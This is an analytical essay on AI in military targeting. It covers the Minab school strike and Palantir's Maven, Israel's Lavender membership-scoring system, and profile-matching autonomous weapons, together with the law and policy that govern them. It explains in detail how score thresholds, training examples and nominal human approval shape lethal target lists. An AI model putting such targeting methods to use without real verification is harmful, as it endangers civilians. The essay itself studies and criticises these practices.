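The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Cohen reports that a general from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial version in April and that CENTCOM then held on to it. As of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike either. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that it was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, gave Congress another reason in May, calling the case "complex" because the school lay on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief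 says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026).

Politics may also have delayed the report. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the elections of 3 November. Crust News is a partisan outlet, but senators from both parties have also been impatient. In June they added a clause to a draft defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The Pentagon was much quicker in 2021, when it took responsibility within a month for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

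Because of this delay, nearly everything known about the targeting error comes from anonymous officials, some of whom have agencies or colleagues to protect. Their accounts agree well on the stale entry and the unlinked note, but less on the role of AI.

### Did Maven matter?

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is a decision-support system that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. Officers can use it to plan a strike in minutes, which used to take hours or days. It can also suggest and rank targets and propose weapons. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in the campaign.

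Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and sources disagree about how much Claude did. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude helps find points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources said the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a fixed site that analysts had listed long before. Albergotti thought AI would probably have avoided the error, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

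The dates support the first part of this account. The building had become a school by 2016, and the Pentagon did not start Project Maven, the programme behind the system, until 2017, so the classification did not come from a model. But the claim that AI would have spotted the school concerns a check that nobody is known to have run, and it doesn't show what the software in use that day did with the entry.

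Just Security suggests that Maven may instead have passed on a human error and made it look like fresh analysis, if the system took in old DIA codes without verifying them. An officer who sees a site on a ranked list, with a weapon already matched to it, may reasonably assume that somebody has checked what the site is. This would be a form of automation bias, although the officer would be trusting the software about something it had never examined.

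The other argument against Maven is about speed. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

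But commanders here did not face the kind of deadline that the enemy imposed on a Patriot crew. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a site with recent images and search for it online. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 people. The half-hour is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer. The New York Times reports that the DIA and its imagery counterpart have dozens and perhaps hundreds of analysts working with the military's regional commands. It seems that checking the first day's fixed targets would have been feasible if commanders had started a week earlier or accepted a shorter list.

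Maven may have made the longer list possible, but nobody had to use it. Cooper described the opening attack as nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, so planners had managed about half as much without Maven. A commander in a hurry could also have approved an entry like the Minab one in 2003.

Neither side can prove its case without records that the Pentagon has not published. Those who blame people alone would have to show that Maven neither proposed the school nor raised its priority, and that reviewers had as much time as they would have had without the system. Those who blame Maven would have to show that the old DIA code passed through it and that its output changed what somebody did. Logs showing who opened the entry, for how long, and which images were on the screen would help a great deal.

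It would be most useful to know what happened to the warnings about old data. If MIDB flagged the entry but the flag did not appear in Maven, the connection between the two systems removed the best reason for doubt. If the flag did appear and commanders dismissed it, the software worked as intended and the decision to go ahead was theirs. CNN's sources describe something closer to the second case, but the public accounts do not trace the Minab entry from MIDB to Maven.

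More recent reports give AI a larger role than officials did in March. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Crust News, the unpublished inquiry found overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. O'Connor also cites multiple media reports that list overreliance on AI as one of the causes. That finding, if the published version contains it, would not clear the people involved, because they would be the ones who relied too much on the tool. On the present evidence, human analysts created the error and commanders passed up a chance to find it. It is unclear whether Maven made them more confident.

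Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up the same mistake. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such mistakes. The Decoder reports that targeting experts propose one such feature, which would automatically check target lists against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

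### Was the check feasible?

The extent of the attackers' duty to verify the target at Minab depends on the time and resources they had, so an honest mistake does not by itself prove a breach. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the strike with this standard, because the site was fixed, the data were years old and ordinary satellite images showed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

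Cooper's point about the missile site is the best available argument for haste. Commanders may have feared that weapons at the base would soon be fired at American ships. That fear would justify attacking the base quickly, and perhaps accepting some risk to people nearby if the expected harm was not excessive, but it would not make the school a target. The attackers were using precise weapons against separate buildings, so they could have left one building out while they checked it.

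The presumption that a school is civilian could not help much, because it applies in cases of doubt and the database entry was unambiguous. The re-verification alerts should have raised doubt about the entry. A sensible procedure would treat an overdue entry as unverified and bar its use until somebody had looked at the site again.

A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Just Security argues that a prosecution under international criminal law would normally require intent and knowledge, and that a US court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic. In September, however, according to Crust News, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

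The warnings could become important here, because commanders who knew that their data were old took a risk with whoever was in those buildings. But the published evidence so far supports only the claim that they knew some of several hundred entries might be wrong, not that they knew a particular entry was a school.

### Belgrade and Kunduz

American forces had made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it used outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The databases that should have protected the embassy still listed it at its former address. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence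 effort" but had suffered because staff were overstretched.

The Belgrade strike had a real intended target but the wrong location. In Minab the location was right, but the description of it was about ten years old. In both cases the error survived largely because the officers who used the intelligence believed that the people who supplied it had checked it. Belgrade happened long before Maven, which gives some support to those who blame people. But it also shows that the military had known about this weakness for 27 years when it added faster software to the process.

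On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on a trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but CENTCOM's investigation, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. When the coordinates for their intended target, a building held by the Taliban, led them to an open field, they searched nearby for something that matched its description and chose the hospital. An up-to-date database would have saved the school in Minab if planners had used it, whereas the crew in Kunduz had no access to an entry that was already correct.

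## Lavender and the scoring of people as enemy members

An analyst or planner had individually nominated most of the sites on the US target list for Iran, in some cases long ago. In October 2023, the Israeli military wanted to attack thousands of people in Gaza whom nobody had nominated because the military did not know who they were. According to six of its intelligence officers, it found them with a program called Lavender, which estimated how likely each resident was to belong to an armed group.

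The officers spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The Israeli military denies much of what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the reports unless the military opens its systems to outsiders, which it has not done.

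### What the officers described

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom the military might attack at home. Staff had to gather evidence of his role, find his house and establish when he was there. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six officers, adds that a legal adviser then signed off on the decision. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, commanders extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so most people in the new category had no file.

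Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Nobody has published how many of those people the military later attacked.

At first, officers used the ratings only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without studying the raw intelligence or the reasons for a rating. An officer whom the article calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women. At that rate, one officer could have checked all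 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

The cut-off score changed with the demand for targets. B. said that on a day without enough targets, superiors shouted for more and "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer said that because the number of attacks had fallen, he added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a program that tracked when marked people came home. The military preferred to strike these men in their houses, so a strike on someone wrongly marked could kill his whole family. Two officers said that the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

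Some of the pressure for more targets came from the prime minister. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Daniel, 2026) relays an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets.

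The six accounts are not entirely consistent. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, much of it was over by the time the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said that tens of thousands of marked people were added to the tracking programs some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The disagreement considerably affects how many deaths one can attribute to the software.

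### The military's reply

In a statement published by the Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military said Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

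The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) gave a fuller account that June and updated it on 19 October 2026. By this account, an analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians. A person's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for treating him as a target. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the military also said that such tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

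Blanchard and Bruun note that decision-support systems can describe information, predict something or recommend an action. The military says that Lavender only describes information, while the officers say that it predicted who was a militant and that they treated its predictions almost as orders. A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University supports the officers' claim about prediction. In it, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that built Lavender, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people make the final decisions. +972 Magazine does not quote him naming Lavender, so the military may have meant its denial to cover only that database, but it plainly had a tool that scored people.

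The two sides contradict each other less directly about human review. The military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) tries to reconcile the accounts, and much depends on whether people really vetted the software's classifications.

More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's abbreviation for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One said he knew of hundreds of cases in which a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying, when he cleared the strike. The film strengthens the evidence that officers knowingly approved attacks on families, but it is not an independent check on the Lavender article,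 because Abraham made both and had already used some of the soldiers' accounts in his articles.

The government was hostile to the film. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that the chief of staff called it an attack on the state and promised to look into legal action, although military officials had not yet seen it. Two opinion pieces object more specifically. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to operational decisions and that the witnesses saw only part of the process.

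Legal studies have found against the military. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) discusses an analysis which found that Lavender violates the law of war. Such studies depend on published accounts of the system, which they cannot confirm without access to it.

### How examples define a member

An analyst or commander decides to add each person to a named list. That decision may be wrong, but an investigator can ask who made it and on what evidence. A membership score is instead based on decisions about other people. Analysts give the software examples of known members, and it finds the features that distinguish them from the rest of the population. It then rates people no analyst has examined by how closely they resemble the examples.

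The examples serve as the definition of "member", so nobody has to write one down, but the hard cases remain. One officer asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the organisation without a salary, or if he left it years ago. If the people who pick the examples include such men, the software will look for more men like them.

The officers did not say exactly which data Lavender used, but the commander of Unit 8200 listed some likely features in a 2021 book on target machines, written under a pen name. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These features may indicate membership in peacetime. In a war, families flee and people lose their phones or lend them to relatives, so the same features become common among civilians. Because of this drift, a model trained on peacetime records would give many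 displaced people higher ratings even though nobody had altered it.

Human Rights Watch (2024) says that Lavender and three other Israeli tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A commentary from the Lieber Institute similarly objects that a shared nickname or a second-hand phone can incriminate civilians whose link to a militant is coincidental.

The choice of training examples also seems to have caused problems. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil-defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Suppose a rescue worker in the training data spends his days phoning colleagues, hospitals and government offices. The software learns that such calls are typical of members, and it raises the ratings of nurses and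 clerks who make similar calls. Wrongly including the rescue worker on a list of named targets would have endangered only him.

The ICRC counts people as members of an armed group only if they have a continuous combat function, and working for a government that Hamas runs is not such a function. A police officer or rescue worker may still lose protection while taking a direct part in hostilities, but a score for how closely someone resembles enemy members does not measure that.

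B. also recalled times when the military defined an operative more broadly and the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel", along with police officers. He said these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. The military could have caused this by lowering the cut-off, which would admit people who resemble the training examples less, or by choosing the examples more loosely, which would change whom the software compares people with. An officer who sees only a longer list would need the training records to know which had happened.

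### Why a small error rate can spoil a list

Civilians far outnumber fighters, much as friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles over Iraq, so there are many false matches here too. An invented example shows how moving the cut-off changes their number. Of a million adults, 30,000 are members of an armed group. At a strict cut-off, the program marks 90% of the members and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else. At a looser one, it marks 95% of the members and 3% of everyone else.

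| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members marked | 27,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 |
| Others marked | 9,700 | 29,100 | 19,400 |
| Total marked | 36,700 | 57,600 | 20,900 |
| Share wrong | 26% | 51% | 93% |

About a quarter of the people on the strict list are not members, even though the program correctly classifies 99% of non-members. Loosening the threshold raises that share to just over half. The last column matters most for an officer who loosens the threshold because he has run out of targets. He already has nearly all the members the program can find, so 93% of the people he adds are not members.

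The total of 36,700 is close to Lavender's reported 37,000 only by coincidence, and the example cannot be used to estimate Lavender's real error rate. In the reported check, 10% of a sample was wrong. To match that rate while still finding 27,000 members, the invented program could wrongly mark only about 3,000 of the 970,000 others, or roughly one in 320.

Lavender's accuracy may not have stayed at 90%. If it had, a list of 37,000 people would contain 33,300 real members. The Guardian cites a pre-war US and Israeli estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 people in Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad members, new recruits or an estimate that was too low could explain the difference, but Lavender would also have needed to find nearly every member of both groups. It is at least as likely that the longest list was less accurate than the sample, or that it used a broader definition of membership.

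A sample also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew it. Each time officers lowered the threshold, they needed a new sample, preferably drawn from the people they had just added. None of the officers mentions a second check. Sylvia (2025) argues that the threshold affects how well a whole campaign distinguishes fighters from civilians, and that a low threshold could make the campaign effectively indiscriminate.

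### Signature strikes and counting the dead

Long before Lavender, the United States inferred enemy membership from patterns of behaviour in its drone "signature strikes". In Pakistan and Yemen, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, the pattern was sometimes simply being a man of military age living in a particular town. The article also cites a 2015 finding by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, that the United States confused civilian and combatant conduct in certain cultures when carrying out these strikes.

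If officials write such a pattern down, a lawyer can object that it also fits farmers or wedding guests. A pattern that software has learned from hundreds of features is much harder to criticise this way. The score also comes with a name and a house, so it looks more like an ordinary entry on a target list, although the evidence that the man is a fighter may be just as indirect.

American officials also argued about whom to count as a combatant after a strike. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence denied that the government treated every such man near a target as a combatant. In the same statement, the Director estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones since 2009 had killed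 between 64 and 116 non-combatants, far below the estimates of independent groups.

A counting rule like the one reported in 2012 would conceal errors, whether or not American officials used it. If officials presume that an unidentified man is a fighter both when they attack him and when they count the dead, they record his death as a success. Lavender's accuracy check may have had the same weakness. Staff reportedly tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which can easily include a policeman. If the checkers used the same loose category as the people who trained the software, they would have marked its worst mistakes as correct.

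### Did a person approve each strike?

The military's main defence is that a human identified each target and another approved each strike. The officers say their approval added almost nothing, and B. called himself "a stamp of approval". They do not claim that Lavender launched attacks by itself.

Approval works as a check only if the person giving it can discover that the software is wrong, and listening for a man's voice is a poor way to do that. If half of the wrongly marked people in the invented strict list were women, the check would remove the 4,850 women and reduce the share of errors from 26% to 15%, but every wrongly marked man would stay on the list. B. said that Lavender's most common mistake arose when a target gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these mistakes.

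Grobman's point about inputs is correct but limited. Commanders had further decisions to make about timing, weapons and expected civilian deaths, but they made them on the assumption that the target was a fighter. If nobody after the analyst reconsiders that assumption, the score determines whether the target is treated as a member, however many people sign the order. The officers who relied on one database entry at Minab had the same problem.

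Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he had a point, since grief and anger also lead to mistakes. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working by hand in those weeks, and it might have been higher than 10%. Another officer thought junior militants did not justify the time a proper check would take. That argument is weaker, because the military created most of the work itself by choosing to attack junior militants at home. It could also have kept using Lavender as it did at first, to suggest names for analysts to investigate.

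The presumption of civilian status protects each person individually, so an average error rate is also the wrong way to judge whether a list respects it. Even if a 10% error rate were acceptable, a list that is 90% correct overall can include people near the cut-off who are more likely to be civilians than fighters. A reviewer who sees only that a man is on the list cannot tell whether he is one of them.

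Human involvement matters for responsibility. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses that people remain in charge of these systems. By the officers' account, people decided to include junior members, chose the training examples, accepted the 10% error rate and lowered the threshold. Those decisions affected far more lives than any single approval did, and the individual approvals reveal little about them. Ben Daniel similarly argues that lawyers who examine attacks one at a time learn almost nothing about the combined result of thousands of attacks.

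The military could answer much of this by publishing how many marked people its analysts rejected, and it could do so without exposing any intelligence source. In its own sample, one name in ten was wrong, so analysts who examined each name independently, as its rules require, should have rejected roughly a tenth of them, and a larger share each time the military lowered the threshold. If the analysts rejected hardly anyone except women, the officers described the review correctly.

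## Weapons that attack whatever matches a stored profile

Each name on Lavender's list identified a particular man, and an officer decided, however quickly, to attack him. With some other weapons, a commander chooses only a kind of target, such as enemy radars, and sends the weapon to an area where there may be some. Which radar it hits, and when, depends on what its sensors detect.

*Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, contrasts matching a stored profile with older ways of aiming. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", the place and time they expect the target to be, while a weapon with a stored profile applies force to a "what", meaning anything that matches the profile. Landmines, naval mines and some guided missiles have worked this way for decades, so the method is much older than artificial intelligence.

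### From sensor to strike

In all these weapons, a sensor takes a reading, and a mechanism or program compares it with the stored conditions. If the reading meets them and no other setting prevents firing, the weapon fires without anyone looking at the reading first.

A landmine's profile may be just the stiffness of a spring. Moyes uses thresholds of 10 kilograms for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kilograms for an anti-vehicle mine. The designers intended the first for enemy soldiers and the second for vehicles, but each mine explodes under anything heavy enough. A child can set off the first, and a farmer's tractor will set off either.

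Designers can add conditions to a profile so that the weapon hits fewer of the wrong things, but it then misses more of its intended targets. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander might use it safely on a road that carries only army traffic, but it could do great harm to civilians on a road they also use.

For this reason the limits of area and time, which Moyes calls the "envelope", matter as much as the profile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone's software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 500, and the drone searches an area with 200 civilian vehicles and no enemy ones. The chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. If the operator shrinks the area so that the drone passes only 20 vehicles, the chance falls to about 4% with the same software. Real errors are less independent than this calculation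 assumes, because if one drone wrongly matches a truck, the next drone probably will too.

### A ship's gun and a radar hunter

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles just before they hit a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without operator input. Its target profile is based mostly on movement, since few things other than missiles fly fast and straight at a warship. The gun has a short range, and the sailors supervising it can switch it off.

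The Israeli Harpy has a more precise target profile and much wider operating limits. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The Harpy detects radar transmissions. Types of radar differ in frequency and in pulse length and spacing, so a stored pattern can identify an air-defence radar fairly well. According to WJLTA's *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021), the Harpy can stay in the air for up to two and a half hours, which makes it hard to place in the Pentagon's usual categories of autonomy.

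In two and a half hours, a crew may drive its radar into a town and park beside a block of flats. The signal will still match the profile, and the match will be correct because the radar is still a military objective. But the profile contains nothing about nearby civilians, and whoever launched the drone weighed the risk to them before the radar moved.

The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always under human supervision. The good record of guns like the Phalanx is therefore due in large part to their surroundings, and is weak evidence of how a similar weapon would perform over a city.

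### Learned recognition and the drones in Ukraine

Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise tanks, because nobody can write down the conditions under which a patch of video shows one. The network learns which visual features go with the label. In flight, it marks objects in each frame of video and gives each one a label and a score. The designer or operator chooses the score above which an object counts as a match, a choice that also mattered a great deal with Lavender.

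The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to put this software on drones, because jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. A former Pentagon official who worked on US autonomy policy writes in War on the Rocks that the war showed AI-enabled weapons to be useful and necessary for this reason. In the simpler version, the pilot chooses a target on the screen and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it. The ICRC does not count this as autonomy in the relevant sense, because a person picked the target. But much of the same equipment can also find the target, and then the only safeguard left is any requirement that a person confirm it.

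Published accuracy figures are few and measure different things. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That figure measures how often drones hit a target that a pilot has usually chosen, not how often software would choose the wrong target on its own. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

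Both sets of figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and current software is probably better. Neither includes how often the software misclassifies civilian vehicles as military ones, which is the figure that matters most to a civilian driver. A network could find every tank in a valley and still be dangerous if it also identified combine harvesters as tanks.

The drop in performance in snow is a form of drift. The network learned what tanks look like from its training pictures, and its performance is uncertain when the weather, camouflage or vehicles change. An engineer can work out what will trigger a weapon that uses a spring or a stored radar pattern, but can only test one that uses a neural network, and the tests cover only the conditions somebody thought of.

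### A class of objects or one object?

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at "a specific military objective". Someone who fires at a tank in their gunsight clearly directs the attack at such an objective. It is less clear whether someone who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a valley does.

On a generous reading, "the enemy's tanks in this valley" is specific enough, and a strike on a tractor is an accident. US policy leans slightly toward this reading, since it allows semi-autonomous weapons to engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A strict reading requires the attacker to have a particular tank in mind, which would rule out many weapons, including the Harpy, that navies and air forces have used for decades with little controversy.

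The ICRC takes a position between these. It accepts that the user may not know which object will trigger the weapon, but requires the user to make sure before activation that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. Suppose nine army trucks and one aid agency's truck would all match the profile. If the user could reasonably expect the aid truck to trigger a strike, activating the weapon is itself an indiscriminate attack under this test, even though nine of the ten trucks are military.

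Sari argues that this puts too much of the verification before launch. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which actual object the attacker will hit. A commander sending a drone after rocket launchers can do much of the first three in advance, but not the fourth, because the drone has not found a launcher yet. Since the duty concerns the actual object, Sari concludes that no one can fully meet it when the weapon is activated, and that it continues until the weapon has identified its target.

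If he is right, something has to complete the verification after launch. A person could do it over a video link, but jamming may have cut that link, and the risk of jamming was one reason to use the weapon. Otherwise the machine's own matching has to count as part of the verification, and the ICRC insists that nobody may delegate legal judgements to a machine. The attacker also can't finish assessing proportionality until the verification is complete, because weighing civilian harm against the value of a target requires first establishing that there is a lawful target.

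A 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Sari cites, leaves open how far ahead of a strike a commander may make the legal assessments, how long they stay valid, and whether somebody must keep them current once the weapon is active.

In practice, the dispute matters most where military targets and protected objects are mixed. If a commander knows that only enemy warships can enter a stretch of sea, any ship that triggers the weapon will be a lawful target, so it hardly matters which one does. Where protected objects might match the profile, the ICRC would forbid the launch, while Sari's approach requires asking who or what will check the particular object. The ICRC's rule is easier to enforce because an investigator can ask what the commander knew at launch, but Sari's approach describes more accurately what happens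 afterwards.

### Why a tank fits a profile and a surrender does not

A tank's shape, heat and sound come from its military purpose. An object that matches a tank's profile is therefore usually a military objective, and it generally remains one between launch and strike. A requisitioned van looks the same whether or not it is carrying troops. The ICRC would therefore limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that, like tanks, are military by nature.

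For people, legal status depends mostly on facts that are not physical. A camera cannot record the motives and allegiances that often determine whether someone is a civilian, and gestures of surrender are ambiguous without context. Wounds are physical, but wounded soldiers do not all look alike, since they may lie still, thrash about or crawl towards the enemy for help. A person's status can also change within seconds, long after the operator has released the weapon.

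Engineers could add a second profile that blocks an attack when the camera detects raised hands or a dropped rifle. This would save some lives, and there seems to be little reason to omit it from a weapon that can attack people. But, as with a friend-or-foe transponder, the lack of a signal would prove little, because smoke or darkness can hide a surrender and an injury can prevent a soldier from signalling one. The camera may also miss soldiers surrendering inside a vehicle, so even a weapon with a perfect tank profile could attack people who have surrendered.

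The ICRC also warns that when an army uses many such weapons at once, and the weapons cannot recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, they may keep striking until nobody is left. Depending on the circumstances, this could break the old rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

### The rules the ICRC wants

The ICRC has called for a treaty that would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, on the area, duration and number of strikes, and on use near civilians. It also wants a human supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off. Article 36 proposed something similar in 2019 and would also ban weapons that can change their own profiles.

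The ICRC is most worried about software that goes on learning after launch, but the wording of its first prohibition might also cover an ordinary neural network whose matches nobody can fully explain. That would depend largely on how much testing is enough to meet the "sufficiently" standard.

States have already regulated target profiles, though not by that name, in two treaties that allow weapons to detect vehicles but not people. In 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and destroys itself if it fails.

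The ICRC also argues that its ban would codify what armies already do, since they use autonomous weapons against objects and not people. Libya may be one exception. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had pursued retreating fighters with drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself.

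### The case against new rules

Opponents of a treaty reply that the law already forbids everything that is wrong with these weapons. An army may not use a weapon that it cannot direct at military objectives, whether the fault is in the software or the hardware, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I must review every new weapon before adopting it. The ICRC partly agrees, writing that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it argues that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would settle this before the weapons spread.

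That answer is persuasive for limits on area and duration, because the Protocol gives no figures and each army now decides for itself. It is less persuasive for the ban on targeting people, which does more than clarify the law. A state that thinks it can lawfully use such a weapon, say against uniformed soldiers on a front line with no civilians, would have to give up that use.

The other argument is that machines may do better than people. Fear and haste have killed many civilians. A soldier at a checkpoint who fears a car bomb may shoot a family because waiting could be fatal. A drone has no life to lose, so its designers can make it wait for better evidence, and it does not act out of panic or revenge. But the advantage comes from being able to wait, and a remotely piloted drone gives its operator much of that advantage while keeping a human in charge.

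The claim also needs evidence that compares soldiers and weapons on the same task under the same conditions. Bloomberg's figures favoured the soldiers, though only for recognising tanks. Even if the error rates were equal, frightened soldiers would make different mistakes on different days, while a thousand drones with the same profile would all misidentify the same kind of tractor until somebody noticed and changed the software.

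### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive that the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

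As Lawfare explains, DoD Directive 3000.09 bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need an extra senior review before development. Many people wrongly believe that it bans autonomous weapons. The directive excludes mines, although they are the oldest weapons with a target profile. It also does not cover cyberspace capabilities, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

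The part closest to Moyes's envelope is a set of requirements that Senator Gallego (2026) described in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Weapons must work as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow somebody to terminate an engagement. Gallego feared that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 would lead to a hurried revision of the directive that shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met it.

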